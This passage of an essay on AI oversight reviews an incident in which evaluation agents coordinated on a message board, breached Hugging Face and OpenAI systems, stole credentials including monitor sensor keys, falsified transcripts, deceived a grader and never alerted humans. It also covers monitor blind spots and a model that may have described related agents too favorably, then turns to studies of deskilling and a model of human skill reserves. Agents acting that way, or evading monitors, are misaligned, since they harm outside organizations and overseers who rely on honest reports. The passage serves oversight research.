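| OpenAI agents use a message board | May 12 | Internal team, around May 26; response leaders, after July 6 | 2 weeks; at least 8 weeks |
| OpenAI agents gain control of the package service | June 26 | Monitoring tool and on-call staff, June 27; full response, July 5 | 1 day; 9 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 13; OpenAI, July 20 | 2 days; 9 days |
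| OpenAI agents attack OpenAI's own systems | July 9 | Monitoring tool, then responders, July 19 | 10 days |
| Access to a Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI, in August | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations | April | Anthropic, by its disclosure on July 30 | At most 4 months |
| Gemini case | May | Confirmation in September | At most 5 months |

The last two rows give only upper limits on how long it took to notice the problem, because a company usually finds a problem before it discloses or confirms it. Anthropic, for example, may have known about its breaches well before July 30. The Hugging Face rows are more informative because they show who or what first saw the problem separately from who eventually acted.

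All of these intervals are much shorter than the 12 months that a typical employee fraud lasts in ACFE's data, but agents also work faster. An employee in a payables department who takes a year to steal $100,000 leaves time for somebody to get suspicious. At Hugging Face, agents went from running their first commands on one production machine to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in with its own agents, more than 16 times as long.

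### What AI monitors could add

If people are slow to act on what they see, perhaps an AI monitor could watch the agents while a few people handle the response. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But OpenAI had concentrated them on employees' use of coding agents and gave less attention to research workloads like the ExploitGym runs, so the incident mostly shows what happens without such monitors.

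The best argument for AI monitors is that they can check far more of what agents do than people can. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. One million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if every transcript were only that long, reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or more than 32 years of full-time work, for a few days of agent activity. No plausible number of staff can watch agents at this level of detail. The finance department in the opening example produces less text, but its ten employees would also have to rely on samples, while a monitor could check every entry.

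Monitors are also fast. OpenAI has since expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour, and OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

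The rule on pausing may matter more than the monitor. On June 27, responders had a correct alert and let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to justify continuing. This might not have changed the outcome, because someone who expects a hacking test to look like hacking could have treated the alert as a false alarm. But the rule makes pausing the default, even when the person on call has no seniority.

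OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Its coding product also has a feature called auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen and can block them or ask the user. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

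These claims are encouraging, but OpenAI tested its safeguards on an incident it already understood. Recognizing a known attack in old records is easier than detecting the next one, which may look different. The METR and Redwood investigation does not confirm the claims either. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (the short summary, not the full report of the same title) that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope and that the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published.

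OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and that rate determines how many people a company still needs. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents over five days, roughly the scale of these evaluations, and the monitor wrongly sends a page for 1 percent of them. At half an hour each, those 300 false alarms take 150 hours to check, which is more than one person could do in five days working around the clock. At a rate of 0.1 percent, checking them takes 15 hours. At the higher rate, the company hires more responders, accepts constant interruptions or starts to let alerts through unchecked, as people do with an agent's requests for permission. Clearing an alert quickly also requires someone who understands the work well enough to recognize when a strange action is harmless.

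### When monitors miss the same things

Adding a second monitor helps much less if it tends to miss what the first one misses. Dung and Mai warn about this correlated failure, and a small calculation, again using numbers that are only illustrative, shows how much it reduces the second monitor's benefit.

Suppose that a monitor misses 10 percent of misbehavior. If two such monitors fail independently, both miss the same problem only 1 percent of the time. Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they share. In 5 percent of cases neither can see the problem. In the other 95 percent, each misses it independently with a probability of about 5.3 percent, which keeps each monitor's overall miss rate at 10 percent. The chance that both miss it is then

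0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or 5.3 percent, more than five times as high as with independent monitors. A third monitor with the same blind spot only brings the figure down to 5.0 percent. A person who catches just 30 percent of what the first two monitors miss brings it down to 3.7 percent. So a mediocre human reviewer can be worth more than another good monitor, provided that the reviewer sees the work from a different angle. A monitor from a different developer, with different training, could offer some of the same benefit.

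The person in this example has to look at work that the monitors have passed, because somebody who only answers alerts can correct false alarms but cannot catch what the monitors missed. A company that keeps ten people to respond to alerts therefore loses the incidental detection that the payables clerk provided.

OpenAI draws a related lesson for computer security, that each objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. Independence is hard to maintain, because a monitor may fail together with the system it watches if that system can get the monitor's credentials. During the July 19 intrusion, in the hours between the alert and the shutdown, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's internal store, including credentials for the sensors of its cybersecurity monitoring tool.

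Monitors also need accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, apparently as tests and always in ways that were easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its monitors use. It's unclear how these findings fit together. The falsified parts may not have been in those logs, or OpenAI may be describing a different set of attempts.

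Chain-of-thought monitoring also works only while a model's written reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing. The reasoning of the agents in this incident was unusually easy to monitor. According to OpenAI, they were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the automated grader, and METR found that they did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, even when they were trying to disguise their actions. A monitor that does well under these conditions might do worse with a model that writes less or expects a monitor to read its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. If that trend continues, a company that has replaced its staff with chain-of-thought monitors could have weaker oversight after each model upgrade, even if nobody decided to reduce it.

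### Agents that saw the attack

Agents that do employees' jobs could also take over the clerk's incidental kind of noticing, by reporting what they come across.

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, where the attack was visible. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human or considered it. Between three and six considered it, and none tried. The main reasons for not reporting were that it was not part of the agent's task and that the agent saw no easy way to reach anybody. Some agents treated the message board as the authority. One agent that came across a private key called for urgent containment, but it addressed the call to the other agents.

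Many agents stayed silent even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in.

One agent saw that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets, judged this to be malicious activity and refused to get involved. It presumably didn't alert a human, since METR found no agent that did. In another case, an agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and first asked about it on the board. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea. METR thinks the agent that objected had probably taken part in the attack. The agents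 had some scruples and could act on them, but this almost never protected anyone outside the group.

Like an employee who refuses to join a fraud but tells no one, the agent that declined may have made the misbehavior a little harder to carry out, but it didn't help anyone detect it sooner.

The experiment in *I must delete the evidence* left open whether AI agents would report misconduct by other agents. This incident is a closer test, and the result is bad, although the test conditions were poor. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. If one copy is disposed to keep quiet, the rest probably are too, so 1,200 of them may be little better than one observer. The agents also had no reporting channel. ACFE found that frauds were shorter and caused smaller losses at organizations with a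 hotline, and nobody knows how these agents would have behaved if their instructions had included one. A developer could find out at fairly low expense by planting misbehavior where agents will come across it and counting the reports.

METR's finding is weaker evidence about monitors whose only job is to look for misbehavior. A model that stays silent because reporting is "not my task" might report reliably when assigned to do so.

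### Using AI to investigate AI

METR's own investigation was a trial of AI oversight. Three people could not read all the records, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This let them reconstruct in days an incident that they could not otherwise have investigated in the time they had. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI, and METR took no other payment.

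The investigators acknowledge that they took some time to realize their analysis agents had missed a large amount of data when preparing one figure. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

The model also tended to describe the agents it was reading about too favorably. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the agent that proposed the change had approval from the message board. The human investigators had to correct this second opinion,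 which came from a system similar to the first.

GPT-5.6 Sol had itself accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch it lying in its analysis, but could not rule this out, and says its methods would not have been robust against deception. The model was well placed to protect the other agents. There is no evidence that it did, and ordinary unreliability would explain everything METR describes. But if a more capable and more deliberately deceptive system misbehaved, investigators who used a close relative of it would have no good reason to trust the result.

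The same caution applies to some of METR's numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for the agents that considered alerting a human and may have missed some, so the true number may be higher than three to six. METR knows that the model missed several cases when it searched for falsified transcripts, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. Missed cases would probably not change the conclusion about reporting, since even ten times as many cases as the model found would be under 5 percent of the transcripts.

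The investigators limited the damage by reading selected passages themselves, tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them and asking OpenAI's researchers how the data had come together. This was often difficult because the transcripts took a lot of context to follow and the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports. But they knew enough about how such models behave to find some of the answers suspicious. A company that relies on AI monitors needs a few people who can do the same with its own work and can still read the underlying records.

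## How skills fade when AI does the work

After a finance department hands its work to AI, its skill reserve can shrink in three ways. The ten supervisors could get worse at bookkeeping because they seldom do any, new recruits might never have reconciled an account by hand, and the people who know the suppliers best could leave. These losses happen at different speeds, and researchers have studied some much better than others.

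### Practiced people getting worse

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to this rate when doctors who had begun using the software worked without it.

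*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI software was introduced. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the examinations they performed without it (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

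It is much less clear whether the doctors lost skill. The study compared two periods and had no control group, so the patients may have differed, or detection may have been falling anyway. Gan and Gan point out that the doctors' effort may also have changed. Doctors who are used to the software might look less hard without it, and effort is easier to restore than skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the published objections. One is that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which would have helped to distinguish less effort from less skill. Another is that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with skill loss, though a study of this size could easily miss a moderate fall in advanced growths,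 which are rarer.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of the Polish study, and Yuichi Mori is an author of both. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

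| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. But the Norwegian study doesn't rule out a fall among the experienced doctors nearly as large as the Polish one. Their 95 percent confidence interval extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, equivalent to a detection rate falling from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some deskilling, and three of the seven performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

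Pedersen and colleagues think that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling might therefore disappear after people stop using the software. If so, staff could regain their skills after an organization turns its AI off, but supervisors' skills would be weaker while the AI is running, which is when they have to notice misbehavior. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection held up after the software was introduced, but in that study too, doctors may have been improving for other reasons.

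Pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying time. Only two said they at least sometimes practiced with neither the autopilot nor the display that shows how to move the controls. The 16 pilots still handled the plane reasonably well by hand.

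The 16 pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with navigation and with recognizing failures than with handling the controls. None of them had kept up the older method of navigating by radio beacons. When they had to use it, they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet. The researchers had also secretly disabled the warnings that announce instrument failures, to see whether pilots would recognize the failures themselves. In one test, they blocked the air-pressure system behind the airspeed readings, so that every airspeed display was wrong and comparing them did not help.

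Casner and colleagues had an experimenter ask the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20 percent of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7 percent when they flew with the least automation. Pilots' performance on the cognitive tasks was associated with how often their minds wandered under automation. This suggests that supervising can maintain a skill if the supervisor keeps working through the problem. Airlines expect crews to check the flight computer's descent point with a rough calculation of their own. A supervisor in the finance department could likewise estimate the month's rebates before opening the agent's figures.

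The study is small, and it can't measure how much skill the pilots had lost because nobody had tested them before they got used to automation. But a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, cited by Gan and Gan, points to the same conclusion. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. The pilots who practiced more may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding is a reason not to count someone as part of the skill reserve just because she did the job for 20 years.

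Gan and Gan also cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which found that unused skills decay faster when they are cognitive or depend on accuracy than when they are physical. Bookkeeping is cognitive and depends on accuracy. However, the ten supervisors in the finance department still look at the accounts every day, so they have not stopped the work altogether.

In the earlier calculation about observers, ten people took ten and a half months on average to notice the rebates. If each became 21 percent less likely to notice, which is the relative fall in the Polish study, the wait would grow to about 13 months. Cutting the department from 200 people to ten had added more than nine months. Unless skills fade much more than they did in Poland, losing staff slows detection far more than losing skill does. Fading skill probably does more harm when the remaining ten people have to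 do the work themselves.

### Newcomers who never learn

An expert who is out of practice may only need a refresher, but someone who never learned the job would have to learn it from the beginning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized experiment on learning with AI. The participants were 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

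The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper and a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the work, both give 17. The largest gap was in debugging, which means finding out why code doesn't work. The AI group was also not significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

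The assistant did not harm everybody's learning. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
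| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

According to Anthropic, the programmers without AI averaged 67 percent, so those who used the assistant to understand the code learned about as much. But these groups are very small, and people chose how to use the AI. The programmers who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able, and would have done well anyway.

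The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what someone would know after a year in a job. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were new to the library, and a true beginner might do worse or better. In an early pilot, 35 percent of the group that was supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about a quarter still did despite explicit warnings. A company that tells its trainees to reconcile one account a week by hand should probably check that they aren't using AI.

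Other trials found different average effects, but fairly consistent differences between ways of using AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test. Those who had used an assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. In another set of trials with 1,222 people, assistance reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, with the harm concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

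In colonoscopy, too, learning with AI may help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with detection software scored better on quality measures in their later, independent examinations than doctors who had trained conventionally. They compared only six doctors, using existing records, so other differences between the doctors could explain the result. The software marks a spot and leaves the doctor to decide what it is, which is closer to a hint than a solution. An AI agent that closes the books without help gives a trainee much less to learn from.

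### Whether newcomers get the job at all

All of this matters less if companies stop hiring beginners. The best-known evidence on hiring is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used US payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. The paper ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). This is a relative gap and does not mean that 19 percent of them lost their jobs.

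Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. According to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK.

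The gap has several rival explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the pattern in the original version of the study. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. Remote work is another possible cause, since many office jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and managers may be reluctant to train beginners over video calls. The gap persisted when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work, partly with data from Lambert and Schindler. They also argue that remote work would not explain why the gap is concentrated where AI automates tasks.

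Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how much education an occupation requires. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons other than AI. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. AI seems to me a likely contributor, but its share could be fairly small.

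Even if AI caused the whole gap, a shortage of experts would take years to develop, because a 23-year-old who isn't hired today would have become a supervisor in about 2036. That gives employers time to change course, and IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring. How much this adds to the skill reserve depends on what the recruits do, since a trainee who spends two years approving an agent's work could end up like the programmers who let the assistant write everything.

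A single company can also hire experienced people instead of training its own, which works as long as other companies keep training beginners. If every finance department does this, there will eventually be no experienced people left to hire.

### Experts who leave

When the company lets 190 people go, it can keep the knowledge that is in manuals, but it loses the rest the same day. Economists call this unwritten knowledge tacit knowledge. People learn it from experience, and often they haven't written it down because they couldn't fully explain it. The payables clerk may know that one supplier always pays its rebates late, and that another's invoices look strange every December for a harmless reason. She has never written this down because nobody asked and she doesn't think of it as knowledge.

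An exit interview won't recover much of what the clerk has noticed. She would have to guess which of thousands of details will matter to someone else, and she recognizes many of them only when she sees the account. She could perhaps teach them to a colleague who worked beside her for a year.

Tacit knowledge may also explain why AI has so far affected young workers more than older ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment declined in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which can be written down, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge. They suggest that AI replaces what people learn in formal education and makes senior staff's experience more valuable. But senior staff gained that experience partly by doing the routine work that AI is now taking over, so a company can increasingly rely on its experts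 while removing the jobs that train new ones.

If that explanation is right, most employers have a reason to keep their experts for now, which fits the finding that experienced workers show no comparable gap. Unlike the finance department in the example, most companies would lose experts slowly, through resignations and retirement. If 10 percent of the remaining experts leave each year and nobody replaces them, about six of the original ten are left after five years and three or four after ten years.

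Companies may also fail to count this loss before they automate. Gan and Gan note that standard cost-benefit analyses of automation omit the erosion of tacit knowledge. They cite a procedure proposed by de la Chica Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) that puts a price on this erosion and can support keeping a role even when the standard analysis supports automating it.

AI might preserve some of the knowledge that a company loses when it replaces staff. An agent that has processed a supplier's invoices for three years has records of every December when they were unusual, and could summarize those records for a new employee. Most departing clerks leave less behind. But the company would then depend on the agent to explain the work, and would need that explanation most just after discovering that it couldn't trust the agent.

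None of the studies above measures how much worse an organization gets at detecting errors when its experts leave. The colonoscopy and pilot studies follow people who are still in their jobs.

### What carries over to misaligned systems

Knowing how to do a job helps people see when somebody else has done it badly, so the debugging result is worrying. The programmers who had used AI were weakest at debugging, the skill they would most need for checking AI-written code. The pilots' trouble recognizing failed instruments is a similar weakness.

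None of these studies measures whether people can detect deliberate deception by an AI system, or whether practice makes them better at it. Unlike a polyp or a blocked sensor, a misaligned system might try to hide its misbehavior and give reasons to believe its output is correct.

Skill may help staff catch a deceptive AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate. A deceptive system can easily produce both, but they are less likely to persuade someone who can work out a supplier's rebates from the supplier's own statement. However, Mitchell and colleagues also warn that experts rely too much on AI, especially for work slightly outside their expertise, so a good accountant may be easy to fool about tax law.

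Catching deception may also take skills that bookkeeping doesn't teach, such as the METR investigators' knowledge of how AI models tend to behave. A company could keep all its accountants in practice and still have nobody with that knowledge. An AI system that had learned which entries the accountants usually check could also misbehave in the others, where their skill wouldn't help.

An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Accountants who still do the work and accountants who have only supervised AI for a year or two would review the same set of books, which would contain both ordinary mistakes and false entries that the researchers had told an AI system to disguise. If the practiced accountants caught more of both, the evidence from colonoscopy and aviation would apply fairly directly. If the disguised entries fooled both groups equally, keeping people in practice would still help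 a company take its work back from AI, but it would do little to help the company notice when it needed to.

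## How much human skill to keep in reserve

A company that wants its accountants to stay in practice has to decide how much practice to pay for. Reconciling accounts by hand is slow, and in most months it will look like a waste because the automated checker catches nearly everything. Gan and Gan, of Texas A&M University and Redwood Research, built a mathematical model of this decision. They chose its parameters for illustration, so the results below follow from assumptions and are not measurements of any real organization. The model is still useful because it shows how a company that fully expects its checker to fail sometimes can end up with very little skill in reserve.

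### A scale for detection

The model uses signal detection theory, a standard way to study how well people tell signal from noise. Suppose a reviewer gives every ledger entry a suspicion score. The scores of sound entries form a bell curve, and the scores of entries with a certain kind of error form another of the same width, further to the right. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). If d′ is 0, the reviewer can't tell bad entries from sound ones. If it is 3, the curves overlap only a little.

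The reviewer flags every entry that scores above some threshold. Gan and Gan assume that the organization tolerates false alarms on 5 percent of sound entries, which puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average sound entry. The probability of detecting a bad entry is then

Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

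In the model, d′ depends on three sources of evidence, whose contributions add up once d′ is squared:

d′² = baseline + K + checker

The baseline is what people without special training would notice, K is the skill of trained staff, and the last term is the automated checker's contribution. The squares add because combining independent evidence is like averaging repeated measurements. Averaging four equally good readings halves the random error, which doubles d′ and quadruples d′².

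An organization with a baseline of 0.25, a K of 2.46 and a checker that adds 6.25 has a total of 8.96. Its d′ is the square root of that total, 2.99, and its chance of detection is Φ(1.35), or 91.1 percent. If the checker fails, the total falls to 2.71, d′ falls to 1.645, and the chance of detection falls to 50.0 percent. With the baseline alone, the chance would be 12.6 percent.

### Why a better checker leaves a smaller reserve

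If the same organization raised K by one unit, detection would rise from 50 to 61 percent while the checker is out of action, but only from 91.1 to 93.5 percent while it works. With a better checker, worth 16 instead of 6.25, the extra skill would add about a tenth of a percentage point, because detection would already be above 99.6 percent. The skill costs the same to maintain in all three cases, so the expense is harder to justify when the checker is better.

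In Gan and Gan's model, the organization chooses how much to spend on maintaining human skill. It loses 15 percent of its skill each period and can replace what it loses by leaving some routine work to people or by paying for training. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, in outages that average about eight periods, with about 33 periods of normal operation between them. The organization knows all this and bears the full harm from the errors it misses, so its choice doesn't result from complacency or from pushing losses onto others.

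The table shows where three such organizations end up after a long stretch without an outage, and what happens when the checker then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill (K) | Detection while checker works | Detection when it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
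| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Using the best checker instead of the weakest raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0 to 21.5 percent at the moment the checker fails. With the best checker, the organization keeps no routine work for staff to practice on. It still pays for a little training because, in the model, the first units of training cost less than practice.

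The organization with the best checker recovers fairly fast and is only about 6 points behind after ten periods. It starts rebuilding skill at once because an outage makes skill much more valuable. These calculations optimistically assume that new training takes effect in the next period. If training took four periods to help, K would fall from 0.48 to 0.29 in the meantime, and detection would drop to about 18 percent before it improved. An organization that expected such slow training might have kept more skill to begin with.

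The value of human skill also depends on how long the checker's outages last. Gan and Gan compare long outages with scattered ones, where both take up a fifth of the time. When outages are scattered at random, a first unit of skill is worth the same whether or not the checker is working today. When they are long, that unit is worth more than twice as much during an outage as it is while the checker works. With long outages, an organization therefore has more incentive to rebuild skill after a failure than to maintain it beforehand. A buyer can't tell which kind of outage to expect from a supplier's promise that its checker will be available 80 percent of the time.

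### Average losses and a guaranteed minimum

Over the long run, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. During outages, the organization with the best checker does worse, missing 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent for the other. A manager who minimizes expected cost will accept this tradeoff because the gains while the checker works outweigh the extra losses during outages, but a manager who must guarantee that the organization can always detect at least half of the errors can't accept it.

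In this example, the guarantee of enough skill to detect half of the errors during any outage adds fairly little to the expected cost. Starting from the same amount of skill as the others, the organization with the best checker has an expected cost of 0.701 per period, counting both the harm from missed errors and the cost of practice and training. The guarantee adds 0.106, or about 15 percent, for a total of 0.807. This is still much less than the 1.203 for the organization with the middle checker. The other two organizations already hold enough skill to meet the guarantee. In this model, an organization does best by buying the best checker and spending some of the savings on practice that it would otherwise have cut.

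Stricter guarantees require far more skill. Detecting 90 percent of errors without the checker requires a K of 8.31, more than three times what the organization with the middle checker holds. Detecting 99 percent requires a K of 15.5.

An organization can also detect more errors during an outage by tolerating more false alarms. If the organization with the best checker accepts a false-alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5 percent, it detects 50.6 percent of errors at the moment of failure instead of 21.5 percent, without any new skill. But with 10,000 correct entries a month, the finance department would have to check 2,000 false alarms instead of 500, which ten people might manage for a month or two.

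These results assume that the organization bears all the harm from its mistakes. If it bears only 30 percent, an organization with the middle checker keeps a K of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and detects 23 percent of errors when the checker fails instead of 50 percent. Making it liable for the rest of the harm would restore the higher figures. Liability wouldn't remove the difference between a low average loss and a guaranteed minimum, since the organizations in the table already bear all the harm.

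### Enough skill to last until training works

If an organization starts training people only when the checker fails, the training can't help with decisions made before it takes effect. The organization therefore needs a reserve of human skill large enough to remain sufficient even if it shrinks for a while.

Suppose that it needs a K of at least 1, that 10 percent of its skill fades each period, and that new training starts to help four periods after the checker fails. The existing staff have to cover the decision at the moment of failure and the next three. If they start with K₀, they have 0.9³ × K₀ left at the fourth decision, so the requirement is

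0.9³ × K₀ ≥ 1, or K₀ ≥ 1/0.9³ = 1.372

An organization that starts with exactly 1 unit of skill has 0.90 left by the second decision and 0.729 by the fourth. In general, if a share q of the skill survives each period and training takes L periods, the reserve has to be 1/q^(L−1) times the minimum.

In the earlier example, detecting half of all errors without the checker takes a K of 2.46. With the same rate of loss and the same delay, the organization would need to start with a K of about 3.37, enough to detect 60 percent of errors on the first day. A department that scores exactly 50 percent in a test without its checker would fall below the requirement if it had to wait for new training.

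Gan and Gan count departing staff as lost skill. If resignations take another 10 percent of the remaining skill each period, only 81 percent survives each period, and the required starting reserve rises from 1.372 to 1.88. Trainees already on their way lower the requirement, to 1.11 if they will add 0.3 two periods into the outage. The reserve can also be smaller if doing the work by hand during the outage keeps people's skills from fading.

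The finance department can't learn from any of this how long a period is or how quickly its own people forget. It would have to test them repeatedly to find out.

### Where the assumptions may fail

A better checker might be a reason to keep more skill, if skill and the checker make each other more valuable. For example, a monitor that lists three years of rebates from one supplier is more useful to someone who knows the contract. In Gan and Gan's formula, this can't happen when the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3 percent, and with stricter limits it happens only when the organization detects fewer than half of the errors. But real tools may not follow the formula. Gan and Gan suggest testing the same people with and without the checker. If the checker adds more to d′² for skilled people than for others, its effect on the reserve could be the opposite of the one in the table.

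The formula also assumes that reviewers' evidence is independent of the checker's. When reviewers defer to the checker, they add less than their K, so the formula overstates detection while the checker is working. The same test would show this, because the reviewers' d′² with the checker would be less than the sum of their d′² without it and the checker's own.

The two bell curves may not have the same width either. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) point to studies of visual inspection, such as airport screening, in which a measure that allows for different widths appears more valid than d′. Different widths would change the percentages, but probably not the reason a good checker discourages practice.

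A more serious limitation for AI oversight is that the model starts when somebody recognizes that the checker has failed. In the finance department, everybody believes the monitor is working while it passes the premature rebates, so nobody begins retraining or accepts more false alarms, and the recovery in the table would start only when the auditor finds the pattern. The model is therefore much more informative about reversal than about the detection lag. Gan and Gan recommend regularly testing the checker on new cases from current work, which could reveal a silent failure earlier.

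Their K also refers to one specified kind of error, so it doesn't measure incidental detection like the payables clerk's.

In the model, errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker is working. A misaligned system that chose when to misbehave would wait for the outage, so the 21.5 percent would matter far more than the long-run average. A guaranteed minimum protects better against such a system because it applies on every date, but only for the kinds of error it covers.

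### How much practice a reliable system leaves

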